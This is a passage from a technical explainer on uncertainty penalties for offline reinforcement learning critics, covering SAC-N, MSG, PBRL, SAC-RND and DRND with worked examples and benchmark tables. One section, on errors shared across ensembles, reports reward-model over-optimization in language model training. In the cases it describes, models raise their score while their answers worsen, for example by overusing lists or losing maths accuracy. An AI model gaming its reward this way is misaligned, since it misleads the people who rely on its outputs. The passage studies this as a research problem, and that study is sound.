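In SAC-N, all critics share one pessimistic target. *Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) analyzes a shared target that uses the mean of the critics minus one standard deviation, and shows that sharing can turn the penalty into a bonus for some actions.

Suppose an action is a single number x, each critic is a straight line in x, and the data for some state contain only the actions 0 and 1. Without a penalty, the target for both actions is 5. The state that follows action 0 is poorly covered, and the critics' discounted estimates of its value have a standard deviation of 3. They agree about the state that follows action 1. A shared pessimistic target subtracts the standard deviation, so every critic fits 2 at x = 0 and 5 at x = 1. Every critic then predicts 8 for the unseen action x = 2, compared with 5 without the penalty,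 and subtracting their spread doesn't lower this value because they all agree.

If each critic uses its own estimate of the next state as its target, the targets at x = 0 average 5 with a standard deviation of 3. A critic that fits 5 + e there predicts 5 − e at x = 2. The predictions for the unseen action therefore also average 5 with a standard deviation of 3, and the pessimistic value is 2.

Ghasemipour and colleagues prove the general version for infinitely wide networks, whose training follows a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the neural tangent kernel. Their matrix C records how much raising the target of each recorded pair changes the prediction for each next pair (s′, a′). Let Δᵢ be the part of critic i's predictions for the next pairs that comes from its random starting weights, and let B = 1 + γC + … + γᵗCᵗ, which carries errors back through t rounds of bootstrapping.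 The penalties are then

$$\text{independent targets: } \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[(B\Delta_i)^2\big]}, \qquad \text{shared targets: } B\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_i\big[\Delta_i^2\big]}.$$

With independent targets, the algorithm measures the spread after each critic's error has passed through the backups, and the square root cannot be negative. With shared targets, it measures the spread first and then passes the result through B, which can have negative entries. In the straight-line example, raising the target at x = 0 by 1 lowers the prediction at x = 2 by 1. Ghasemipour and colleagues simulated random problems with linear critics 1,000 times, and the shared penalty became a bonus for at least one next pair in 221 runs. Each run had only 25 transitions and used 60 numbers to describe a state and action, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it occurs with a million transitions.

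Evidence from a second toy problem is more mixed. An agent moves along a line towards a reward at the right end, and the data lack a stretch in the middle. Critics with independent targets were confident to the right of the gap and uncertain to its left, as they should be, because the path from there crosses the gap. But shared targets also gave values close to the independent critics' lower bound. The theorem, which assumes infinitely wide networks, is also an imperfect guide to practical ones. When Ghasemipour and colleagues widened their networks under the theorem's assumptions, the critics' spread became very small. The spread kept its useful shape under a different scaling of the weights that lets wide networks learn features from the data.

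Model Standard-deviation Gradients (MSG) trains each critic entirely on its own targets, without a penalty. The actor maximizes the mean of the critics' estimates minus β standard deviations, with β usually 4 or 8. The targets need no separate penalty because the actor chooses their next actions and already avoids those on which the critics disagree widely. These values of β are much larger than SAC-N's equivalent coefficients. By the formula for the expected minimum, SAC-N would need about 19,000 critics to subtract 4 standard deviations.

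MSG did best on AntMaze. The table compares it with the published scores of CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL), which never uses the values of unseen actions in its targets. The robot walked between hand-picked places in the "play" datasets and between random places in the "diverse" ones.

| AntMaze dataset | MSG, 64 critics | MSG, 4 critics | IQL | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| medium, play | 89.6 | 83.0 | 71.2 | 61.2 |
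| medium, diverse | 88.6 | 83.0 | 70.0 | 53.7 |
| large, play | 72.6 | 46.8 | 39.6 | 15.8 |
| large, diverse | 71.4 | 58.2 | 47.5 | 14.9 |

Versions with shared targets, which differ from MSG in two lines of code, failed on these mazes with both 4 and 64 critics. On locomotion the difference was smaller. With 4 critics, using the minimum as the shared target did as well as MSG, while using the mean minus the standard deviation did worse than a single critic. With 64, the shared minimum got clearly worse on 7 of 12 datasets, while MSG's scores did not change. An and colleagues succeeded with hundreds of critics and a shared minimum, so shared targets do not always fail, but they tested only locomotion and hand manipulation.

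Besides penalizing disagreement, MSG can add CQL's term to the critics' loss. Ghasemipour and colleagues chose the strength of this term and β separately for each dataset, and the best setting included the term on five of the six AntMaze datasets. They found the term necessary for some narrow datasets, such as expert demonstrations, and for robots that a small mistake can topple. They argue that critics trained on data without bad actions have no basis for predicting how bad an unseen action might be.

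With 64 separate critics, MSG trained at about a ninth of the speed of a single critic. Ghasemipour and colleagues therefore tried three cheaper kinds of ensemble that work well in ordinary prediction tasks:

- a shared network with a separate output for each member,
- a single network that receives several inputs at once and returns one prediction for each,
- a shared set of weights that each member rescales in its own way.

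The first of these methods trained eight times as fast as 64 separate networks. On locomotion, the third did best, and the efficient ensembles were competitive with standard methods. On AntMaze, all three failed in most settings, with both 4 and 64 members. This is probably because members that share weights also share errors, though the experiments do not isolate the cause.

### Training the critics on unseen actions

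SAC-N and MSG leave the critics' estimates for unseen actions to extrapolation. Pessimistic bootstrapping (PBRL), from Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trains on them directly. Let U(s,a) be the standard deviation of the critics' estimates. On recorded pairs, critic k trains towards

$$r + \gamma\big[Q_k(s',a') - \beta_{\text{in}}\,U(s',a')\big].$$

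PBRL also takes recorded states, lets the current policy choose actions in them, and trains critic k towards

$$Q_k(s,a) - \beta_{\text{ood}}\,U(s,a),$$

with a floor of 0. No reward or next state is available for these actions, so the target is simply the critic's own estimate with the penalty subtracted. If a critic values an action at 5, U is 3 and β_ood is 1, the target is 2. Fitting it pushes the estimate down in proportion to the disagreement. The push stops where the critics agree, whereas CQL pushes down the policy's actions regardless. β_ood starts large, because early estimates of both value and uncertainty are poor, and shrinks during training.

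The coefficient β_in worked best between 0.0001 and 0.01. At 0.01, a spread of 3 lowers a target by only 0.03, so most of the pessimism must come from the unseen actions. Other tests support this. When Bai and colleagues replaced the sampling of unseen actions with standard methods for keeping a network smooth, none of the methods worked. Subtracting U from the recorded reward did not help either, like the reward penalty that TD3-CVAE's designers rejected. Setting the targets of unseen actions to 0 made the agent too pessimistic.

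For linear problems, Bai and colleagues show that the spread of a bootstrapped ensemble estimates the penalty of pessimistic value iteration, β√(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ). The matrix Λ must include the recorded features and something in the directions the data do not cover. Pessimistic value iteration adds the identity matrix for this purpose. Sampled unseen actions can replace the identity matrix if their features cover every direction, and the penalty is then a valid uncertainty quantifier if the targets for these actions are correct Bellman updates. The agent does not know the correct updates, so the theorem does not cover the targets that PBRL uses.

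PBRL averaged 74.4 on fifteen locomotion datasets with ten critics, compared with 67.4 for CQL. A variant that adds a fixed random network to each critic averaged 76.7. The trainable part of each critic has to learn to cancel the random part on the data. Where data are missing, the random part remains and the critics disagree, much as an RND predictor fails to match its random network there. EDAC averaged 82.9 on the same datasets, but An and colleagues trained it for three million steps, while Bai and colleagues trained PBRL for one million.

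### Errors that every critic shares

The penalty disappears when all the critics make the same mistake, like the five that overvalued driving down the stairs. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out the consequences for panels of models that grade other models' answers, and their algebra applies equally to critics. Write the error of member j as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all N members and the uⱼ are independent of c and of one another. Then

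$$\text{variance of the mean's error} = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{N}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{N-1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}(u),$$

where disagreement is the average squared distance from the mean. Adding members removes the individual errors and leaves c untouched, while disagreement does not depend on c at all. Nor can any other calculation on the members' scores reveal c. If all the true values were higher by some amount and all the errors lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical.

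If every pair of members has errors with correlation ρ, averaging N members reduces the variance only as much as averaging N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, 10 members reduce it as much as 1.8 independent members would, and 500 as much as 2.0. Correlation also limits how far the minimum falls below the average. If the critics' errors have a correlation of 0.96, the minimum of 500 critics is only about 0.6 standard deviations of the error below their average, about the same as for two independent critics.

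Critics can share errors because they have the same architecture and learn from the same data. In SAC-N they also train on the same targets, so an error in a target affects every critic. EDAC makes the critics' gradients differ near recorded actions, and MSG removes the shared targets, but neither method can detect errors that come from the data or the architecture. PBRL doesn't penalize an unseen action that all critics overvalue equally. Such shared errors may be why MSG benefits from CQL's term, which lowers an action's value even when the critics agree about it. Even when critics don't share errors, the spread of their estimates can be too large or too small, because these methods don't compare it with the critics' actual errors.

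Ensembles have had similarly mixed results in language model training, where a reward model learns from comparisons between responses and then scores what the language model writes. Training against this score can lead to over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while the responses get worse. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, used five reward models and took either the lowest score or the mean minus a multiple of the variance. This prevented over-optimization when they picked the best of many sampled responses, but with reinforcement learning they also needed a small penalty for moving away from the original model. They judged quality with a larger reward model, which had also labeled the training comparisons. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human comparisons and got less encouraging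 results. Ensembles helped, especially when the members came from separate pretraining runs, but every member rewarded some of the same flaws. After training, about 50 percent of an assistant's answers were lists, compared with 8 percent in the comparison data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) likewise concludes that ensembles cannot eliminate the problem without extra information about OOD responses. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained on the average score of four different models, including itself. Its accuracy on school mathematics problems improved at first and then fell while the score kept rising. Pessimistic combinations of scores have not clearly beaten averaging either. Afrin and Shihab used five judges to choose among 32 answers to each mathematics problem, and the ensemble chose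 slightly better answers than single judges did on average. Neither the minimum nor an uncertainty penalty was measurably better than the plain mean, but the small model that wrote the answers solved only 3 percent of the problems, which left little room for differences.

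## SAC-RND: making the random-network penalty work

Random network distillation (RND) adds only two networks to an agent, while SAC-N sometimes needs 500 critics. But Rezaeifar and colleagues rejected RND in favor of an autoencoder, because in their test its error was about the same for recorded and random actions. Nikulin and colleagues repeated the test and found that RND did distinguish the two. An agent with RND as its penalty still learned badly, however. They found that the actor could not find the actions with a low penalty, and that combining state and action differently in the random network fixed this. The resulting agent, SAC-RND, is SAC with two critics and the redesigned penalty.

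### The detection test, repeated

Like Rezaeifar and colleagues, Nikulin and colleagues used Walker2d's medium dataset. They concatenated the state and action and fed the result to both networks. After training the predictor on the recorded pairs, they computed its error for recorded actions, uniformly random actions, and recorded actions with added Gaussian noise. For comparison, they trained 25 critics as in SAC-N and used the standard deviation of the critics' estimates as a second score.

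Both scores were lowest for recorded actions and highest for random ones, and RND separated the groups about as well as the 25 critics did. Nikulin and colleagues then searched the earlier work's public code for an explanation, and the only difference they found was that the earlier predictor had two fewer layers than the random network. In a master's thesis on the same experiments, *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Random Network Distillation*, Nikulin (2023) calls this the main difference.

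A predictor that is too small can't match the random network even on the recorded data. Suppose lack of data adds about 1 to the error on a random action. If the predictor fits the recorded data almost exactly, recorded actions have errors near 0 and random ones near 1, which are easy to tell apart. If a small predictor's errors already range from 2 to 6 on both kinds of action, an extra 1 on the random ones is hard to detect. Nikulin gives the same explanation and concludes that the predictor needs at least about as much capacity as the random network.

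A predictor that is too large might copy the random network everywhere, even on unfamiliar inputs. To avoid this, Nikulin and colleagues gave both networks the same four layers, whereas Burda and colleagues had given their predictor extra layers. But equal sizes don't guarantee a reliable score. *Mitigating Overgeneralization in RND via Spectral Target Design* (Jeong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) traces low errors on unfamiliar inputs to the way the two networks interact.

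### An actor that gets stuck

Nikulin and colleagues added the RND bonus to SAC and subtracted it in both the critics' target and the actor's objective. Training was unstable, and the agent's average score on the locomotion datasets stayed very low. So the earlier conclusion that RND did not work as a penalty was correct for this design, though the reason given for it was probably wrong.

A bonus can separate familiar from unfamiliar actions and still be hard for the actor to reduce by gradient descent. Suppose an action is a single number x between −1 and 1, the only recorded action is 0, and the bonus is

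$$b(x) = x^2 + \tfrac12\big(1 - \cos 4\pi x\big).$$

The bonus is 0 for the recorded action and averages 0.83 over uniformly random ones, so it would do well in a detection test. But an actor that starts at 0.6 follows the slope down and stops at about 0.49, where the bonus is 0.24 and rises on both sides. Only an actor that starts within about 0.26 of the recorded action will reach it. Raising the penalty coefficient makes the slopes steeper but does not move the minima.

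To test whether something like this was happening, Nikulin and colleagues removed the critics and trained the actor only to minimize the bonus. They ran the experiment on the medium datasets of all three robots and averaged three runs. If gradient descent worked, the actor's bonus should have fallen to the level that recorded actions have at the end of the predictor's training. The actor's choices should also have moved closer to the recorded actions in the same states, because these have the lowest bonus.

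With concatenation, the bonus on the actor's actions stayed far above the level for recorded actions, and those actions moved further from the recorded ones during training. Since the experiment had no critics, wrong value estimates can't explain this.

The actor's bonus and its distance from the data were both high, so the actor was failing to find any low point of the bonus. If it had been exploiting errors in the bonus by finding strange actions with a wrongly low bonus, its bonus would have been low while its distance from the data was large.

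### Combining state and action

The experiment had several versions, which differed in how the random network combined the state with the action. The predictor concatenated the two in every version.

With concatenation, each unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the state's numbers and the action's numbers. The difference between a unit's values for two actions is therefore the same in every state, and the state can change the action's effect on the network's output only through the later layers.

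Feature-wise linear modulation (FiLM) lets the state multiply the action's features. The network first computes a list of features h(a) from the action. From the state it computes two more lists of the same length, a scale p(s) and a shift q(s). It then combines them as

$$z = p(s) \odot h(a) + q(s),$$

where ⊙ multiplies the lists entry by entry. Suppose a feature is 2 for one action and 3 for another. A state with scale −2 turns this difference of 1 into −2, and a state with scale 0.5 turns it into 0.5. The state thus controls how much each feature of the action matters, and in which direction. In SAC-RND, the FiLM step is in the random network's next-to-last layer, before the activation function. All of its weights are random and stay fixed.

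A bilinear layer is more general. Its k-th output is

$$z_k = s^\top W_k\, a + u_k^\top s + v_k^\top a + c_k,$$

with a separate matrix of weights Wₖ for each output. The first term multiplies every number in the state by every number in the action. For Walker2d, which has 17 numbers in its state and 6 in its action, that makes 102 products per output. FiLM is a special case with far fewer weights. The experiment also included a gated version, in which the state multiplies each feature of the action by a number between 0 and 1.

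Only the FiLM version succeeded. The actor's bonus fell to the expected level, and the distance between its actions and the recorded ones quickly reached its minimum. The actor still got stuck with the bilinear and gated versions, so multiplying state and action is not enough by itself.

Nikulin and colleagues then plotted the bonus for a small problem with four states, where each action is a point in a square. In each state, the recorded actions are sampled uniformly from a region in a different corner of the square. They trained one predictor against a random network with concatenation and another against a random network with FiLM. At each point in the square, they drew an arrow showing where the bonus falls fastest, which is the direction an actor would move.

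With concatenation, the arrows were noisy, often led to local minima, and pointed to the recorded actions only from a small area around them. With FiLM, the arrows led to the recorded actions from every point of the square in all four states, so an actor with a FiLM penalty can reach the data from any starting point in this problem.

The picture does not show why a random multiplication should make the bonus smoother, and it covers only two action dimensions. Nikulin acknowledges that it doesn't prove the same happens in general and relies on results with simulated robots for support. Those robots have three to eight action dimensions, so evidence for larger action spaces must come from other tasks.

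A larger experiment tried 13 ways of combining state and action in each of the two networks, or 169 pairs, and measured how closely an actor that minimized the bonus matched the recorded actions. Bilinear layers throughout the random network did about as well as FiLM but require much more computation. The best results came from combining state and action in the predictor's last layer and in all of the random network's layers. SAC-RND instead uses a bilinear layer at the start of its predictor and a single FiLM step in its random network. Nikulin warns that the best arrangement could change with new environments and datasets.

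The predictor's design was chosen by the agent's return. Full agents with FiLM in the random network and one of four kinds of predictor were compared by their average scores on the medium, medium-replay and medium-expert datasets for Hopper and Walker2d. The bilinear predictor scored 99.9, FiLM 95.0, concatenation 89.6 and gating 67.3. An ordinary predictor was therefore good enough for a strong agent once the random network used FiLM, although a poor choice could still lower the score by about 30 points. These six datasets also count towards the main results, which therefore benefit somewhat from choosing the predictor on test tasks.

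### The algorithm

SAC-RND trains in two phases. In the first, the predictor f̂ learns to match the random network f on the recorded state-action pairs. During this phase the algorithm also keeps a running standard deviation σ of the squared error. Both networks then stay fixed, and the bonus is

$$b(s,a) = \frac{\lVert \hat f(s,a) - f(s,a) \rVert^2}{\sigma}.$$

Dividing by σ removes the effect of the random network's arbitrary scale. If the network's outputs were ten times larger, the squared errors and σ would both be 100 times larger, so the bonus would stay the same. This is meant to let similar penalty coefficients work on different tasks. The agent still needs a coefficient because the division doesn't adjust the bonus to the size of the rewards or the critics' errors.

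In the second phase, the two critics and the actor train on recorded transitions. The target for both critics is

$$r + \gamma\Big[\min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s',a') - \alpha\, b(s',a') - \tau \ln \pi(a'|s')\Big],$$

where the actor π supplies a′. The last term is SAC's usual reward for random behavior, with strength τ. The actor maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{j=1,2} Q_j(s,a) - \alpha\, b(s,a) - \tau \ln \pi(a|s)\Big].$$

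The gradient of the bonus passes through both fixed networks to the action and from there to the actor's weights.

As in TD3-CVAE, the penalty enters both the target and the actor's objective. Nikulin and colleagues used the same α for the actor and the critics on locomotion, but tuned a separate coefficient for each on AntMaze.

SAC-RND also differs from older agents in ways unrelated to novelty. *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Tarasov, Kurenkov and colleagues, 2023) lists deeper networks, larger batches, a changed discount factor for some tasks, and layer normalization, which rescales the signals between a network's layers and stabilizes the critics. Of these, CQL has only the deeper networks. In another agent, ReBRAC, removing layer normalization alone cut the average locomotion score from 80.6 to 59.2. Some of SAC-RND's lead over older methods may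 therefore come from these choices. The actor-only experiment avoids this problem because it has no critics, but it measures the penalty, not the agent's return.

### Scores, first and second time

The main locomotion results cover 18 datasets: the twelve used for TD3-CVAE, plus an expert and a "full-replay" dataset for each robot. A full-replay dataset contains an agent's whole training history. SAC-RND averaged 85.2, the same as EDAC, while SAC-N averaged 84.4 and CQL 73.6. The paper averages these results over four seeds, but Nikulin's thesis mentions three runs for the same numbers.

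How SAC-RND compares with SAC-N depends on the dataset. SAC-RND scored 97.8 on Hopper's medium data, where SAC-N needed 500 critics to reach 100.3. On HalfCheetah's medium-replay data it scored 54.9, compared with 63.9 for SAC-N, and on Walker2d's full-replay data it scored 109.2, compared with 94.6. RORL, a successor to SAC-N that trains up to 20 critics and makes them smoother, has published scores for only 15 of the datasets. Its average on those 15 is 85.7, which is close to SAC-RND's average over all the datasets but higher than SAC-RND's 82.3 on the same 15.

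SAC-RND leads TD3-CVAE by about 25 points on twelve of these datasets. Part of that lead probably comes from tuning, because Nikulin and colleagues chose a coefficient for each dataset.

SAC-RND averaged 76.6 on the six AntMaze datasets, compared with 83.6 for MSG with 64 critics, 63.0 for IQL and 50.6 for CQL. SAC-N and EDAC scored zero on the medium and large mazes. Nikulin adds that MSG and RORL need a first stage of imitation learning to reach their AntMaze scores, while SAC-RND trains the same way as on other tasks.

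Later in 2023, the same four researchers, with Tarasov as first author, ran SAC-RND again as a baseline for their next method. They used ten seeds and trained each agent for one million steps instead of the original three million. The locomotion average fell from 85.2 to 82.6. Three datasets account for about 60 percent of the drop. Hopper random fell from 31.3 to 19.6, Walker2d expert from 114.3 to 104.5, and Hopper medium from 97.8 to 91.1. SAC-RND remained 9 points ahead of CQL but fell behind EDAC and SAC-N, whose scores the researchers copied from the original three-million-step runs.

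The drop on AntMaze was much larger. The table gives each dataset's average score and the standard deviation between runs. Umaze is the smallest maze.

| AntMaze dataset | SAC-RND, original | SAC-RND, rerun | MSG, rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| umaze | 97.2 ± 1.2 | 97.0 ± 1.5 | 97.9 ± 1.3 |
| umaze, diverse | 83.5 ± 7.7 | 66.0 ± 25.0 | 79.3 ± 3.0 |
| medium, play | 65.5 ± 35.7 | 38.5 ± 29.4 | 85.9 ± 3.9 |
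| medium, diverse | 88.5 ± 9.2 | 74.7 ± 10.7 | 84.6 ± 5.2 |
| large, play | 67.2 ± 6.1 | 43.9 ± 29.2 | 64.3 ± 12.7 |
| large, diverse | 57.6 ± 22.7 | 45.7 ± 28.5 | 71.3 ± 5.3 |
| average | 76.6 | 60.9 | 80.5 |

Chance probably doesn't explain the whole drop. With these standard deviations, the original average has a standard error of about 4 points and the new one about 3, so the 16-point difference is more than three times its standard error. The shorter training may have mattered, since AntMaze gives a reward only for reaching the goal, and this information takes many updates to spread back through the maze. The rerun also used a newer version of the AntMaze datasets. Tarasov and colleagues don't connect the lower scores to either change. MSG scored only 3 points below its published average, so the new conditions did not lower every method's score equally.

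In the rerun, SAC-RND's scores also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of at least 25 points on four of the six datasets. On the large maze with "play" data, one trained agent might reach the goal on 15 percent of attempts and another, trained with the same settings but a different seed, on 73 percent. MSG's runs were much more consistent. Later comparisons have used the rerun's lower figures. For example, *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) takes its SAC-RND baseline from the rerun.

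Tarasov and colleagues also ran SAC-RND on the hand manipulation tasks, which the original paper did not cover. It scored far below plain imitation, averaging 12.9 across the twelve datasets compared with 36.7. It scored 3.4 on the expert data for moving a ball, where imitation scored 101.3, and 24.8 on the expert hammer data, where imitation scored 125.6. TD3-CVAE, whose autoencoder passed the detection test that RND had supposedly failed, had averaged 42.6 on the same tasks.

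These failures are hard to explain if the penalty works as intended. On expert data, an agent with a strong enough penalty should imitate the data closely, because the recorded actions have the lowest bonus and are good. Either the bonus was low for some bad actions, or the actor could not minimize it, or the penalty was too weak. The last explanation is possible, because Tarasov and colleagues tried coefficients only up to 10, and 10 was the best value for the actor on three of the four expert datasets. The actor also has a much larger space to search with a 24-degree-of-freedom hand than with the robots in the actor-only experiment. Repeating that experiment on the hand tasks would show whether FiLM still helps the actor.

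### Time and tuning

Nikulin and colleagues measured how long each method takes for one million training steps:

| Method | Steps per second | Minutes for a million steps |
|---|---|---|
| TD3+BC | 1,485 | 11.2 |
| SAC with 2 critics | 1,285 | 12.9 |
| SAC-RND | 850 | 19.6 |
| SAC with 10 critics | 809 | 20.5 |
| SAC with 20 critics | 559 | 29.7 |
| SAC with 100 critics | 171 | 97.3 |
| SAC with 200 critics | 93 | 178.3 |
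| SAC with 500 critics | 39 | 424.0 |

TD3+BC is TD3 with an added term that pulls the actor towards the recorded actions. SAC-RND takes about 50% longer to train than ordinary SAC. It is more than 20 times faster than SAC with 500 critics, but less than a minute faster than SAC with ten. The benefit is therefore large on Hopper and small on HalfCheetah, where SAC-N needs only ten critics. EDAC is a closer competitor on Hopper because it uses 50 critics there. Interpolating in the table gives about 55 minutes for SAC with 50 critics, and EDAC's diversity term adds to that time.

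In this table, SAC with 500 critics takes 33 times as long as SAC with two, but An and colleagues found that it took only about twice as long. Their two-critic SAC needed 21 seconds per 1,000 steps, or almost six hours per million, so most of that time was probably overhead unrelated to the number of critics. Nikulin and colleagues used Jax, which compiles the training step, and in faster code the extra critics account for a much larger share of the time.

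SAC-RND was slower in the rerun by Tarasov and colleagues, who report about 1.8 hours per locomotion run, more than five times the 19.6 minutes in the table. It isn't clear why, since their time for TD3+BC, 0.2 hours, matches the earlier measurement. On AntMaze, a run took 2.9 hours for SAC-RND and 5.1 for MSG, an ensemble method that scored 20 points higher. SAC-RND's two-network penalty therefore saved less than half of the ensemble's run time.

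Tuning adds more runs. For locomotion, the best α ranged from 0.1 to 25 depending on the dataset, even though the bonus is already divided by its standard deviation. A value chosen for one dataset could be far too weak or too strong for another. In their published code, *sac rnd*, Nikulin, Kurenkov and colleagues (2023) tell users to take the best value for each dataset from the paper's appendix, which isn't possible for a new dataset. On the hand tasks, Tarasov and colleagues tried 25 pairs of coefficients on each of twelve datasets with four seeds, for a total of 1,200 runs. At 1.1 hours each, these took about 1,300 hours of computing.

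Testing the trained policies to find the best one is a bigger problem than computing time. Nikulin and colleagues estimate that SAC-RND needs a budget of at least five policies tested online, or at least 50 episodes at the ten per policy used in the locomotion evaluations. This is easy with a simulated robot, but the owner of the delivery robot would have to try policies with different coefficients near real stairs, and those with too weak a penalty are the most likely to send the robot down them. The critics' estimates are a poor substitute for these tests, since a policy with too weak a penalty tends to have the highest estimated value.

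## SAC-DRND: estimating how often an action was seen

Pessimistic value iteration penalizes a state-action pair in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the pair appears in the data. The error of a random-network predictor doesn't follow this rule, because it also depends on the random network's weights and on how well training went. Yang and colleagues tried to estimate n from the predictor. Their method, distributional random network distillation (DRND), trains one predictor on outputs drawn at random from several random networks. The more often an input occurs, the more this randomness averages out, so the remaining randomness can be used to estimate n. SAC-DRND uses the resulting score as a penalty in SAC.

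### Two faults in the random-network score

Yang and colleagues describe two faults in RND, which they call bonus inconsistency. Before training, every input is equally unfamiliar and should get the same score, but the scores vary because both networks start with random weights. After training, the scores don't reliably distinguish inputs seen often from inputs seen a few times.

An offline agent trains the predictor before using it, but this training changes the predictor mostly near the data. An unfamiliar action that happens to start with a low error can therefore keep it, and its penalty will then be too low.

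To measure both faults, Yang and colleagues averaged KL divergences over 100 randomly chosen data distributions. Before training, the divergence from a uniform distribution was 0.038 for RND and 0.007 for DRND. After training, the divergence from 1/√n was 0.095 for RND and 0.048 for DRND, with a spread of about 0.04 for each. In another test, the inputs were 100 labels, and label i occurred i times. DRND's scores again followed the counts more closely than RND's. This is an easy case for counting because no label resembles any other.

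### Several random networks and one predictor

DRND has N fixed random networks. Whenever a state-action pair x comes up in training, the algorithm picks one of these networks at random and moves the predictor's output f(x) towards that network's output. If x has come up n times, the value of f(x) that minimizes the squared error is the average of those n network outputs.

Let μ(x) be the mean of the N networks' outputs and B₂(x) the mean of their squares. The score combines a distance bonus and a count bonus:

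$$b_{\text{dist}} = \lVert f(x) - \mu(x)\rVert^2, \qquad b_{\text{count}} = \sqrt{\frac{f(x)^2 - \mu(x)^2}{B_2(x) - \mu(x)^2}}, \qquad b = w\,b_{\text{dist}} + (1-w)\,b_{\text{count}}.$$

The distance bonus is ordinary RND with the mean of N random networks in place of one. For linear networks whose weights have variance σ², Yang and colleagues show that its expected value before training is (1 + 1/N)σ²‖x‖². Going from one random network to ten lowers this from 2σ²‖x‖² to 1.1σ²‖x‖², which narrows the absolute gaps between the scores of different inputs. But an input with twice the norm still starts with four times the score for any N, so the linear result does not explain why DRND's scores were also more even in relative terms.

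The count bonus is meant to estimate 1/√n. To see why, note that B₂ − μ² is the variance of the networks' outputs. An average of n independent draws has mean μ and variance (B₂ − μ²)/n. Since the expected square of any random quantity is its squared mean plus its variance,

$$\mathbb{E}[f^2] = \mu^2 + \frac{B_2 - \mu^2}{n}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{f^2 - \mu^2}{B_2 - \mu^2}\right] = \frac1n.$$

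### Testing the estimate by hand

Suppose two random networks output 1 and 3 for some input, and the input comes up four times. Then μ = 2, B₂ = 5, the variance is 1, and the estimate of 1/n is f² − 4. The table lists every possible outcome. Its last column uses the squared distance (f − μ)² instead of f² − 4.

| Draws equal to 3 | Probability | Average f | f² − 4 | (f − 2)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
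| 0 | 1/16 | 1 | −3 | 1 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 1.5 | −1.75 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 6/16 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 2.5 | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

Both columns correctly average 0.25. But f² − 4 has a standard deviation of 2, eight times the value it estimates, and is negative 31 percent of the time. The squared distance has a standard deviation of 0.3 and is never negative.

The difference comes from writing f² − μ² as (f − μ)² + 2μ(f − μ). The second term averages zero, so it adds only noise, which grows with μ. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025), who include all four of DRND's authors, derive the variance for normally distributed draws in *Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation*. With σ² now the variance of the draws, it is 2/n² + 4μ²/(nσ²) for DRND's estimate and 2/n² for the squared distance. Yang and colleagues call the count bonus more reliable at large n because its variance goes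 to zero, but 1/n shrinks faster than the noise. With μ = 2σ and n = 100, the standard deviation of DRND's estimate is 0.4, forty times the correct value of 0.01. Fang and colleagues switched to the squared distance, but tested it only for online exploration.

Real networks have many outputs, 32 in SAC-DRND. If μ is as often negative as positive across outputs, averaging over them mostly cancels the noise term 2μ(f − μ) and makes negative estimates rare. But averaging can't remove the error due to chance in which networks are drawn, because DRND draws one network for all outputs at once. With two networks and a three-to-one split of the draws, the squared distance between f and μ divided by the variance is 0.25 in every output, so averaging changes nothing. With ten networks and unlimited outputs, the typical error would still be about half of 1/n. *Flipping Coins to Estimate Pseudocounts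 for Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Lobel, Bagaria and Konidaris, 2023) uses a similar method that trains a network to predict random lists of +1 and −1, but it flips a separate coin for each of d outputs, which divides the variance of the estimate by d.

The code must handle negative values before it takes a square root. ObjectRL (2025), a library with its own version of DRND, takes the absolute value, limits the ratio to between 0.001 and 1, takes the root and then averages over outputs. Its developers describe the limits as an undocumented feature of the original code. Taking the absolute value first stops positive and negative errors from cancelling. In the example with outputs 1 and 3, this bonus averages 0.64 after 4 draws and 0.51 after 100, while 1/√n falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The example is unfavorable because μ is twice the standard deviation. With μ = 0, the bonus would average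 about 0.8/√n at large n. The library's tutorial, *Example 1*, leaves out the limits, and its bonus for outputs 1 and 3 averages 0.95 after 4 draws.

### Counting pairs that occur once

In a dataset of joint angles and torques, nearly every state-action pair occurs exactly once, so its literal count is 1 and every unseen pair's is 0. A useful count has to pool similar pairs. Lobel and colleagues show what this means for a linear network. The expected estimate of 1/n for an input φ is

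$$\phi^\top\Big(\sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top\Big)^{-1}\phi,$$

where the sum runs over the recorded inputs. Its square root is the penalty of pessimistic value iteration for linear problems, without the identity matrix and the factor β. The count measures how much data the network has in the direction of φ, whether or not φ itself occurred.

Suppose the data contain the input (1, 0) a hundred times and (0, 1) four times. The input (0.5, 0.5) never occurred, but its estimated inverse count is 0.25/100 + 0.25/4 = 0.065, or about 15 sightings. The input (0.1, 0) is estimated at 10,000 sightings, even though the data contain only 104 inputs, because it is short and points in the same direction as (1, 0). This is sensible in a linear problem, where errors in the predicted value also shrink with the length of the input, but a deep critic's errors are not guaranteed to do so.

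The estimated count also depends on the training schedule. Lobel and colleagues store one random list with each recorded state and reuse it in every training pass. ObjectRL's version of DRND makes a new random draw at every update. SAC-DRND trains its predictor for 100 epochs, so with fresh draws a pair recorded once would count as seen 100 times. Relative counts are unaffected, because every pair gets the same number of passes.

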